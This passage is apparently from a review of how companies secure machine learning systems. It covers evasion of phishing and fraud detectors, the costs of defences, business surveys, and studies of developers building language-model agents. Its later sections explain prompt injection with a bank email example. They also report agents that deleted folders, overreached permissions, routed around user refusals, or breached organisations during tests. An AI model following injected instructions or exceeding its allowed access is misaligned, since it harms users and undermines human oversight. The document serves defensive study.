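Another mismatch, in how queries are counted, makes the papers look less realistic. Participants reported how many queries an outsider could make over the model's whole lifetime, while the papers' figures are per attacked input, as a slide by Grosse (2024), in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, shows. At 500 queries per payment, a fraudster who wants to alter 20 different payments needs 10,000 queries, unless he learns a reusable trick from the first success.

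The survey may understate access for other reasons. It counted clients, like employees, as people inside the company, so a dishonest client with permission to query a model might not count as an outsider. Participants could answer "under access control", but the results give no separate figure for this. About 36% of participants did not yet have a model in production, so some of their answers may describe prototypes. However, the survey found no significant link between a company's experience with AI and the access it gave.

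They also found no significant link between access and participants' knowledge of AI security. This suggests that access depends mainly on what the product is for. For example, a public translation service has to accept queries from strangers, no matter how much its developers know about attacks.

### What attackers did instead of computing gradients

An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the model's score. Much of the research on evasion attacks relies on gradients. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals have cheaper methods, and that both attackers and defenders weigh costs against benefits. Several of the paper's authors worked in industry and could describe systems that academics rarely see.

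Their most direct evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 these cases included 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Of these 100, 23 had blurry logos, 20 used cropping and 16 omitted the company's name, all changes that anyone with an image editor can make.

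The search could easily have missed attacks that used gradients. It covered only pages that left the detector uncertain, whereas a good adversarial example may make the detector confident that a page is harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also selected the 100 pages by eye, and researchers often design adversarial examples so that people won't notice the changes. The team admits it can't be certain that none of the 100 pages was made using gradients. The evidence that crude methods work is therefore stronger than the evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

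A second case, Facebook's defence against spam, shows why an attack that works on a single model may fail against a whole system. Facebook first checks whether a script is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer. It then classifies the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught him, and Facebook may respond differently to the same post on different occasions. The trial-and-error search used against the bank's filter would be much harder here, because it depends on the fraudster learning from each score.

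The third case is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries, compared with 9,982 for the fourth-place team, which probably automated its work. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of web pages, and two people finished on day 42. The person in third place finished on day 12 with 608 queries.

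The contest suggests that a query limit would stop an automated attacker sooner than an expert. It's a poor guide to the labour involved, because the 42 days included time when the winners were deliberately waiting to see how others did.

Researchers gave deployed machine learning systems little attention. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. One in five tested a real machine learning system. Sixty-three per cent used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

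*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the 32 incidents it covers resulted from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. Adversarial training would not have been the first defence to add after such an incident. However, the collection may undercount attacks that alter inputs, because they are harder to recognise than a stolen database.

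*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is about machine learning models that detect intruders in network traffic. It argues that outsiders can't see these models' gradients or easily query them, so most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. It cites earlier work led by Apruzzese for the lack of real cases and doesn't add an independent search.

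An attacker may not need gradients to exploit the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. He uses the gradient only to choose where to look first, and can do without it if he can easily test changes on a similar model. The title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues therefore does not mean that a model is safe from evasion if its parameters are hidden.

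### Simpler attacks can be just as hard to stop

Microsoft's 2020 interview study described the lack of protection as a gap that industry had to close. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, a group that included several Microsoft researchers, examined deployed machine learning systems with millions of users and had full access to the systems' internals. Their paper, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), concluded that the most commonly studied adversarial examples were "not a significant concern for real-world deployments".

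Adversarial examples usually involve tiny changes to the pixels of an image. Evtimov and colleagues observed that most relevant attackers can't make such changes, because the model gets its images from a camera. Attackers can instead hold up a printed picture or project a false road sign, which changes the image far more than the studied defences allow for.

Academics often justify strong assumptions about attackers by arguing that a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive a weaker one. This holds only if both attackers make the same kind of change. A filter trained to withstand changes within distance r gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows less but makes changes larger than r. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but think that a company has to start with likely attackers.

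Evtimov and colleagues found simple attacks more likely than computed ones and just as hard to defend against. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have fixed them. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next would process something it was not designed for.

They also found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. They therefore suggest cutting off a user who submits several bad inputs in a row, which can make an attack impractical without making the model more robust. For systems that use video, they suggest checking whether predictions jump between frames, because physical adversarial objects often fooled the model in some frames but not others.

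Changing a deployed model was often difficult. Other software depended on its outputs following a certain pattern, and some teams had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and put separate checks in front of it. This gives companies an engineering reason to avoid adversarial training, which developers barely mentioned in the interviews.

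The paper doesn't name the systems or count the weaknesses, so outsiders can't check how typical they were. Its findings come from people who looked for ways into the systems, whereas the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed reported the access they knew about.

### When a defence pays for itself

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include costs in their threat models. The example below does this for the bank's fraud filter, using invented numbers.

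The filter scores six million payments a year. Adversarial training lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, which means 60,000 more mistakes. If a mistake costs five euros on average in staff time and lost business, the defence costs C = €300,000 a year. Suppose at most one evasion attack succeeds each year, with probability p, and causes a loss of L = €2 million. Adversarial training prevents a share e = 75% of that loss. It pays if

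p · e · L > C, so p > 300,000/(0.75 × 2,000,000) = 20%.

The defence is worth buying for a bank that expects such an attack every three years, but not for one that expects it once in ten years. The decision also depends on the bank's other options. For example, a limit on queries might cost €20,000 a year and prevent half the loss, and adversarial training would then prevent 75% of the remaining loss.

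| Choice | Yearly cost | Loss prevented if an attack comes | Pays if the yearly probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | €300,000 | €1.5 million | 20% |
| Query limit alone | €20,000 | €1 million | 2% |
| Adversarial training added to the query limit | €300,000 | €0.75 million | 40% |
| Adversarial training alone, if an attack costs €20 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 2% |

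The query limit is worth having at a much lower probability of attack than adversarial training is, and once the bank has the limit, adversarial training becomes harder to justify. A company that uses only general security measures may therefore have chosen well, but it may also never have made this calculation, and its list of defences would be the same in either case.

### If attacks go undetected

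Banks have to estimate p, the probability of an attack in a given year, from attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose 8% of comparable filters have a recorded attack each year. This is below the 20% at which adversarial training is worth its cost, so the bank leaves it out. But if victims notice only one attack in four, the true probability is 32% and the bank should have bought the defence. At that detection rate, adversarial training is worth its cost once the recorded rate passes 5%.

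This assumes that hidden attacks cost as much as recorded ones, but people may notice an attack because it was expensive. If the hidden ones cost only €200,000 each, the expected loss is 8% of €2 million plus 24% of €200,000, or €208,000 a year. Adversarial training would save 75% of this, or €156,000, which is less than the training costs.

A bank can partly check which assumption is closer to the truth, because customers dispute fraudulent payments whether or not anyone knows how the payments got through. Hidden attacks that cost €2 million each would add €480,000 to the bank's average yearly losses. If missed fraud of every kind averages less than that, the attacks are rarer or cost less than assumed. Model stealing and membership inference don't show up in the accounts this way, so a company can go on underestimating them for much longer.

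The surveys give neither p nor the detection rate. In the 2022 questionnaire, 3.6% of respondents described an attack on a model, but that is not a yearly rate. In the survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked how likely participants were to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100. The answers centred on 50 and were spread evenly around it, so the researchers judged them uninformative and left them out. None of the 21 developers Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored for attacks, so a detection rate of one in four may be too high.

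Some defences also go unreported. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that researchers publish attacks on commercial models, while companies have little incentive to describe what stopped an attack. The literature could therefore overrepresent attacks and underrepresent defences relative to practice. This explains less of what the surveys found, because practitioners answered those directly.

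### If the model opens to customers, or the attack is severe

A system's exposure can change faster than its defences. Suppose the bank at first uses its filter only internally, then sells it as a service to online shops, which can submit payments and read the scores. The bank moves from the 25% of projects with no outside access to the 33% with inputs and outputs open. A criminal can now register as a shop, so a 5% probability of attack that justified doing nothing might rise to 30%. By then, other software may already depend on the old model's scores, a problem that Evtimov and colleagues observed.

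For this reason, Grosse and colleagues call their results a momentary picture. They also warn researchers not to rely on generous query limits, since a company can easily tighten them. Companies that rely on strict limits should note that a sales team can ask to relax them. It is best to repeat the calculation before the model opens, when retraining it disturbs the fewest other systems.

Severity is the other main argument for defences against rare attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that attackers have not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a particular model. They still call for defences in advance, because the impact could be high, and even higher with AI agents that can act on other systems. The last row of the table partly supports them, since a defence is worthwhile at a tenth of the probability if the attack causes ten times the loss.

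The average loss can also be misleading when a single loss could ruin the company. A bank can absorb €300,000 every year, but perhaps not €20 million at once, so it may reasonably pay more than the expected loss for a defence, as people do for fire insurance. But this only justifies a defence that works against the attack in question, and Evtimov and colleagues doubt that defences against tiny changes to inputs would stop the attacks most likely to occur.

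For severe attacks, small differences in p can determine whether adversarial training pays. If an attack would cause a loss of €20 million, the training pays at 3% a year but not at 1%. Over 100 filter-years, those rates would produce an average of three attacks and one attack respectively, and chance could easily reverse the order. To tell the rates apart, companies would have to pool records from several hundred filter-years, and those records would have to include attacks that nobody currently looks for.

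## Company surveys by governments, industry bodies and vendors

Governments, industry bodies and security vendors survey hundreds or thousands of firms at a time. Some publish attack rates, which a company would need to decide how much to spend on defences. These rates range from 4% to 71%, mostly because definitions of an attack and respondents differ between surveys.

### What UK businesses mean by AI security

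Interviewers for the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) telephoned UK businesses in January and February 2024 on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They completed 350 interviews, 239 with firms that used AI and 111 with firms that planned to. They asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security, who was sometimes a head of IT and sometimes an office manager.

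The interviewers asked the 239 AI users whether they had security practices "in place explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy". Forty per cent said yes, 47% said no and 13% didn't know.

Most of these firms used AI that others had built. ChatGPT was the product named most often, at 38%, and others named the accounting packages Sage and Xero or the AI tools in Microsoft Office. Only about a fifth of those that used machine learning had developed it in-house. A firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT can't retrain the model, so it can't be faulted for not doing adversarial training. The 47% therefore isn't comparable with the 22 of 25 organisations that told Microsoft in 2020 they did not secure their machine learning systems.

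The "yes" answers are just as hard to interpret. DSIT asked the 150 firms that had or intended to have such practices to describe them. Twenty-nine per cent didn't know, 27% mentioned "firewalls for AI", 19% said they kept personal data from third parties, and 7% named logins or passwords. A "firewall for AI" could be a filter on a language model's inputs and outputs, or the office firewall. Another 5% named AI-driven attack detection, which uses AI to protect the network rather than protecting the AI itself. The published list contains no model-specific defence unless some of the firewalls were input or output filters.

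About 140 firms had no such practices or did not intend to have any. Of these, 14% had not considered the matter or felt they knew too little about it, which seems like neglect. Others gave reasons that could be sound, for example for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements: 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive, 11% did not use it widely enough, and 10% thought their general security covered it.

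IFF Research (2025), which ran the survey, later reported in a summary that 14% of businesses had not considered cyber security for AI, and put the figure under a heading about businesses that currently use AI. But the 14% is a share of only the 140 firms without cyber security practices for AI, some of which had not yet adopted AI. It represents about 20 firms, or 6% of the full sample.

The survey also produced the lowest attack rate in the range. DSIT asked only firms that had outsourced their AI development about breaches, and 4% said they had suffered one. Another 11% had found a vulnerability but no breach. The report puts the number of these firms at 35, so the 4% is one or two firms, which makes it almost useless as an estimate of how often attacks happen. No whole number out of 35 comes to 4%, so the base for this question was probably slightly different.

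DSIT warns that the results do not represent UK businesses in general. It deliberately included many medium and large firms, and the sample was too small to correct for this by weighting. Only 3% of the businesses that the interviewers called completed the survey. Those that did were unusually well prepared. A third had carried out penetration testing in the past year, compared with 11% in the government's national survey. The share of ordinary AI-using firms without AI-specific practices was therefore probably higher than 47%.

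### The official figure from late 2025

The UK's national survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), is a better guide. For it, the research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. DSIT added the two questions about AI in this edition, so the answers cannot be compared with the 2025 edition.

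Twenty-one per cent of businesses had adopted AI tools, and another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Among these two groups together, 24% had practices "in place to manage the risks from the use of AI technology", with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Another 38% had none but might add some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. DSIT's report describes the 38% as planning to add practices, although the answer they chose was only that they "may".

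The drop from 40% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 does not show a decline in security, because the two samples differ too much. The later figure includes firms that were only considering AI, which are unlikely to have practices for it. If every firm with practices had already adopted AI, the share among adopters would be 24% × 31/21, or about 35%. Firm size could explain the remaining gap. Businesses with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of UK employers but only 39% of the 2024 sample. In that sample, 31% of the AI users of this size had practices.

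The question's wording also changed. In 2025, a firm could answer yes if it barred staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot, because that rule manages a risk from the use of AI, although it doesn't make a model harder to fool.

Business Chief's *Cyber Breaches Survey* quotes an adviser at the security company Huntress as saying that "three in four businesses exploring AI have no security framework around it". But 69% said they had no practices, and about 7% didn't know. The adviser counted those who didn't know as having no practices, as Microsoft seems to have done with its three abstentions in 2020.

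The national survey provides no rate of attacks on AI systems because its list of attack types has no entry for attacks on models. It found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack of some kind in the past year, and 38% had noticed phishing. If someone tricked a company's chatbot into revealing customer records, the company might not notice, or it might report the incident as unauthorised access or under "other types", which 2% of businesses chose.

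### A much higher figure from the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, reports more reassuring results. Sixty-four per cent of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them once.

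The 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics, and cyber security leaders from the public sector and civil society, according to the accountancy and business magazine AB. The World Economic Forum thanks groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance for contributing to the survey. If those groups sent the questionnaire to their members, the sample leans towards people who already take security seriously. Executives may also know that a process exists without knowing whether anyone follows it.

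It was easier for firms to answer yes to the World Economic Forum's question than to DSIT's, since a firm can check a tool before buying it and then do nothing more. DSIT asked a similar question about software in general, and 22% of UK businesses said they considered security to a large extent when buying it. Among large businesses the share was 69%, close to the World Economic Forum's 64%. Many of the organisations in the Forum's sample may be putting AI tools through the same purchasing checks that large companies use for any software.

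Such checks can establish where a supplier stores data and who can log in, but they are less likely to reveal whether someone can evade the model unless the buyer knows to ask. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 39% of businesses said they did not expect AI companies to build in any specific security features, and another 33% were unsure. In the later national survey, 38% said they did not worry much about the security of new software because they bought it from established companies. Siva Kumar and colleagues had found the same trust in suppliers among customers of machine learning services.

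The rise from 37% to 64% probably reflects some real change, as more organisations have bought AI tools and had to decide how to vet them. But a change in who answered the survey could also have contributed, and the increase doesn't show that the assessments were any good.

### IBM's headline figure, reclassified

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) uses research by the Ponemon Institute, which studies data security. The sample was 602 breached organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM (2026) announced in the headline of its press release that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled".

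The attackers in these breaches used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. A criminal can imitate a finance director's voice to get a payment approved even if the company has no models of its own. The headline figure may therefore include almost no attacks on models, and it could be just as high among companies that don't use AI.

Slightly more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, adds that in about one in five of the affected companies, the attacker got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from these percentages.

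| Group | Organisations | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations, each with at least one breach | 602 | 100% |
| Breach of AI models or applications | 120 | 20% |
| Of these, entry through an API, connected application or cloud service | 24 | 4% |
| Of these, entry by another route | 96 | 16% |

Not all of the 96 were attacks on models. Of the 120 affected organisations, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, so an intruder may often have simply opened an AI application and read the data in it. IBM reports average losses of 6.07 million dollars for model inversion and 5.89 million for prompt injection, so some attacks on models did occur, but Joos writes that the problem rarely started with the model. The true share is probably well below 16%, though a few of the API compromises could have involved model stealing.

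All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the 20% is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. If, for example, one company in ten suffers a breach of this kind each year, and a fifth of those breaches involve AI, then 2% of all companies have a breach involving AI each year.

IBM first asked about AI-related breaches in 2025, when 13% of the 600 organisations surveyed reported one (IBM, 2025; American Banker, *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*). A further 8% didn't know whether their AI had been compromised (Digital Watch, *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*). If all of those had been breached, the 2025 figure would already have been 21%, so the rise to just over 20% in 2026 may reflect better detection or more companies with AI systems to attack, as well as more determined attackers.

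Many AI security incidents in 2025 also began outside the model. The most common cause, at 30%, was a compromise in the supply chain, which includes applications, APIs and plug-ins, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

IBM's most prominent finding was that 97% of the affected organisations in 2025, and 92% in 2026, lacked access controls. Without the same figure for organisations whose AI was not breached, these percentages don't show that access controls prevent breaches. If 90% of those organisations also lacked controls, the controls made little difference, whereas 50% would be strong evidence that they help. The Clearview AI incident showed that there are good reasons to restrict access in any case.

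The average breach in IBM's 2026 sample cost $4.99 million, while in the UK's national survey the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was zero and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Both results can be correct, because the UK survey counts phishing emails that did no harm and most of its respondents are very small firms. DSIT has stopped publishing mean costs, since a few organisations can account for most of the total. A small company that used IBM's average as its loss L when deciding on a defence would probably spend far too much on it.

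### Why reported attack rates differ

The highest rates come from surveys about attackers who use AI. QBE's *1 in 3 businesses experience AI-enabled cyber attacks* presents a survey of more than 6,000 businesses in 15 countries, carried out for the insurer in March and April 2026. Twenty-nine per cent of the businesses had experienced an AI-enabled attack in the past year, most commonly phishing.

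Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, surveyed over 200 security leaders and practitioners in the UK. Greenberg, in *Three Quarters of UK Firms Impacted by AI Cyber Threats*, reports that 71% saw AI-powered threats as already having a significant impact on their organisations. That title and Joseph's (2024), *Report reveals that three quarters of UK businesses have been impacted*, both present the figure as a share of businesses, although it is a share of security staff. In the national survey published in 2024, only 50% of UK businesses had noticed any breach or attack. Darktrace's respondents presumably worked for larger organisations, and "impact" may have included the extra work of preparing for AI-powered threats.

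Honest survey answers about AI security incidents can differ widely depending on the question, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in one year, 300 of 1,000 companies use AI and 100 of the 1,000 suffer a serious breach. Twenty of those breaches involve an AI application, and in four of the 20 the attacker exploits the model itself. In the same year, 290 of the companies receive phishing emails or deepfake calls that they believe AI produced.

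| What the survey counts | Among whom | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a model | All companies | 4 of 1,000, or 0.4% |
| Attacks on a model | Companies that use AI | 4 of 300, or 1.3% |
| Breaches of AI models or applications | Companies with a serious breach | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Attacks that used AI | All companies | 290 of 1,000, or 29% |

The last two rows match the IBM and QBE results, yet they are compatible with a rate of attacks on models about 70 times lower than QBE's figure. Without the definition and the base, a reader can't tell which row a headline refers to. The 3.6% that Grosse and colleagues found doesn't belong in any of the rows because it is a lifetime figure for individuals.

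The term "AI incident" may also cover cases with no attacker. Digital Watch's summary of IBM's 2025 report emphasizes shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval or that nobody manages. An employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot has leaked data, but nobody has attacked a model. The right response is a rule for staff or an equally convenient approved tool.

Surveys of executives are likely to report more deepfakes and fewer attacks on models than surveys of engineers, even at the same companies, because the two groups see different parts of the business. An engineer may know that users are probing a spam filter but never hear about a deepfake call to the finance department. An executive will hear about the call if it cost the company money, but probably not about the probing.

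Difficulty in detecting attacks can make the reported rates too low or too high. In the national survey, 69% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees, and DSIT suggests that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying them. Attacks on models are even harder to notice, so surveys probably undercount them. Attacks that use AI are easier to overcount, since recipients can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a phishing email. Most organisations in DSIT's follow-up interviews were not explicitly aware of any attack that had used AI but assumed attackers were using it. QBE's respondents could have made the same assumption and sincerely reported such an attack without evidence that AI was involved.

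### Sponsors with something to sell

Several sponsors profit if readers are worried, including QBE, which sells business insurance, and Darktrace, which sells security software. QBE rounded 29% up to "1 in 3" for its title. IBM, which also sells security software, reports that extensive use of AI and automation in security saved organisations 1.93 million dollars per breach. Organisations that can afford such tools may also have larger security teams, which could account for part of the saving.

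Sponsors are more likely to influence a survey's topic and headline than to invent its results. IBM acknowledged in 2025 that organisations with an AI-related breach were a small part of its sample, which a company would not volunteer if it only wanted to alarm people. But a security company has good reason to ask about AI-powered threats, which its products address, and much less reason to ask whether a limit on queries would have been enough.

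The UK government also had an interest in the results. According to IFF Research, the 2024 survey informed a code of practice for AI security. The code would have been harder to justify if businesses had turned out to be well protected. But DSIT published the questionnaire, the response rates and a warning about the sample, so readers can work out that the survey's 4% breach rate comes from one or two firms.

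### Which figures to use

DSIT's 24% deserves the most weight as an estimate of how many companies protect their AI, because DSIT used a random sample and published the question. The figure covers only businesses that use or are considering AI, which are 31% of UK businesses, so it implies that about 7% of all UK businesses have security practices for AI. The 2024 answers suggest that these practices are mostly general measures. The World Economic Forum's 64% may be a fair guide to purchasing checks at large organisations with security staff, but not to companies in general.

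None of these surveys gives a usable rate of attacks on models. IBM's results are more useful for understanding how attackers get in. They agree with the incidents Grosse and colleagues collected, many of which resulted from ordinary security failures. Access controls and a check of cloud settings are a sensible first step for a company that has just deployed an AI application.

Using the wrong rate could be expensive. In the earlier example, a bank that took IBM's 20% as its own yearly risk would be close to buying adversarial training. If one company in ten has a serious breach each year, the rate is 2%, and even the query limit would only just break even. That 2% still includes breaches caused by stolen passwords and misconfigured servers. However, criminals have far more to gain from beating a fraud filter than a typical company's chatbot, so the bank would learn more from its own disputed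 payments than from an average over hundreds of other firms.

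## Surveys of those who build with language models and agents

Company surveys mostly reach managers, and few researchers have yet asked developers about prompt injection, an attack specific to language models. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, cover risks, permissions or testing in general.

### What prompt injection changes

In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise customers' emails for its staff. A customer ends an email about a lost card with "Write your summary as a limerick", and the clerk receives a limerick. The model gets the bank's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions. Databases had a similar weakness until programmers learned to send commands and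 data separately. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the same fix doesn't work for language models, because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data.

The bank usually has little control over the model itself. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 deployed agents through interviews and found that 17 ran on closed models, which belong to a provider. A bank using a closed model can still change what the model reads, which tools it can use and who checks its work.

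Outsiders can also reach the model without an account. A model that reads incoming email takes input from anyone who knows the address, and one that searches the web takes input from anyone who can publish a page. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 271 practitioners, a quarter of the projects gave outsiders no access, but a developer could truthfully report that only employees use the system and overlook both routes.

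Prompt injection can do more harm once the model can act. If the bank turns its summariser into an agent that looks up accounts and sends replies, an instruction in an email could lead it to send a customer's records to a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection in agents as a problem of what the software is authorised to do, rather than of recognising malicious text.

Narisetty and colleagues, and Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report that in evaluations from 2025 and 2026, attackers who adapted to a defence usually got past it if it relied on the model to resist malicious text. They also report that fixed rules in separate software held up much better in the few adaptive tests so far.

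### Builders limit what their agents can do

Pan and colleagues collected their data from April to November 2025. Besides the 20 interviews, they surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot. They advertised the survey partly through events and an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, so the respondents probably follow research more closely than most developers do. Every question was optional, and some published percentages come from fewer than 70 answers.

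About 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served an organisation's own employees. Teams told the interviewers that they released agents internally first because errors did less harm there and staff could supervise more closely. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams handle security through operational limits like these, though the teams' biggest difficulty was reliability.

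Limiting an agent's steps improves reliability more than security. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 82% of the time, but 50 steps only about 36% of the time. Frequent checks catch mistakes before they build up. An attacker may need only one step, such as sending an email with the wrong attachment, so the limit helps only if someone intervenes before the agent sends the email.

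For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks that agents pose to users. Participants drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls for each. In the bank's case, the risk might be that the agent sends data to a stranger. Limiting access to accounts would address a cause, and alerting the affected customer would address a consequence.

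Nineteen developers discussed inaccurate models, whose errors accumulate over many steps. Ten worried about harm to the tools and data that an agent connects to, and eight about agents that break their own rules. The paper labels the concern of the ten developers "attacks", but it includes accidental damage, so the figure doesn't show how many feared an attack. In one example, IBM's cybersecurity team flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", and the paper mentions no attacker. Respondents to the 2022 questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues similarly mixed up attacks and failures.

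Developers typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, for example to make it respect users' permissions. One developer had noticed that such constraints "are not really constraints". The evaluations support this observation, because written rules are a defence that works only if the model follows them. IBM's teams also used controls outside the prompt. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how prompt injection works.

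| Control | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | The model may refuse a forbidden action | Injected text may override the rules |
| Access control | The agent can't reach data it doesn't need | The attacker misuses access that the task requires |
| Limits on actions | The agent can't send data to a new address | The attacker finds a harmful use for a permitted action |
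| Human oversight | A person can stop a harmful action | The person approves it without reading |
| Cleaning of incoming data | Software removes suspicious text | The attacker words the instruction differently |

Lee and colleagues describe a conflict between usefulness and control, because developers often made agents safer by giving them less autonomy. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends limiting autonomy deliberately. Its designs prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, and the paper works through ten example applications. The bank's agent might choose from a list of prepared replies but be unable to write its own. The IBM developers' restrictions agree with this advice, although they said they lacked mature controls and may have restricted their agents for that reason.

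Teams struggled to tell whether their controls worked. The IBM developers lacked reliable ways to assess them. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and 75% used no formal benchmarks. An expert who reads the bank's summaries can judge whether they are accurate, but will find a prompt injection only if a test email contains one.

The IBM study probably overstates how much attention agent risks receive. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for AI governance, and everyone in the sample had already worked on such risks. The diagrams also left out any risk that a team had ignored. If these developers lacked good controls, developers at smaller companies are unlikely to have better ones.

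### How people approve an agent's actions

Human approval works only if the person pays attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied software practitioners who use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These agents ask permission before some actions, such as running a command or changing a file. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the findings to write an anonymous questionnaire, which 115 people completed. These respondents may include some of the interviewees. They don't necessarily build agents, but they make the decisions that many builders leave to a human reviewer.

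Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. These figures may overstate how careful people are, because 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, even though only 48% said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a three-hour deadline for some work.

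Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. They link this to fatigue, but a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of them. The paper also describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

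Ninety-eight per cent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Read-only access keeps an agent from accidentally damaging files, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, which enters through what the agent reads. When an agent asks to open a web page, the user has to decide before either of them has seen the text, and the request looks the same whether or not the page contains an attack.

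Other limits would help more. Sixty-two per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. An agent without access to customer records can't leak them, whatever it reads. But the bank's email agent needs some of those records to do its job, so its builder can't apply this rule in full.

Some agents did more than users wanted without violating their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that a refusal may apply to one action or to the whole approach, and that current tools don't let users clearly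 specify which they mean.

Only this survey appears to have taken place after the agent incidents of July 2026. That month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. The paper doesn't date the questionnaire, but the researchers wrote the questions after analysing interviews that ran until August.

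The survey can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's behaviour, because nobody asked a similar sample the same questions beforehand. The researchers also dropped a question about unexpected agent behaviour after a trial run because its answer options were too restrictive. One interviewee became more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents, which the paper doesn't identify. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

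### What professional red teamers test

Red teaming could show whether an agent's limits hold when someone tries to get round them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. The interviewees included engineers and managers at technology companies, staff of independent testing firms and university researchers, though the paper's breakdown by employer adds up to only 15. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

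All the participants had dealt with harmful content produced by AI. The researchers excluded people whose tests didn't concern harm to users, such as two who tested AI in textile manufacturing. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often red teamers look for prompt injections that steal data or misuse tools.

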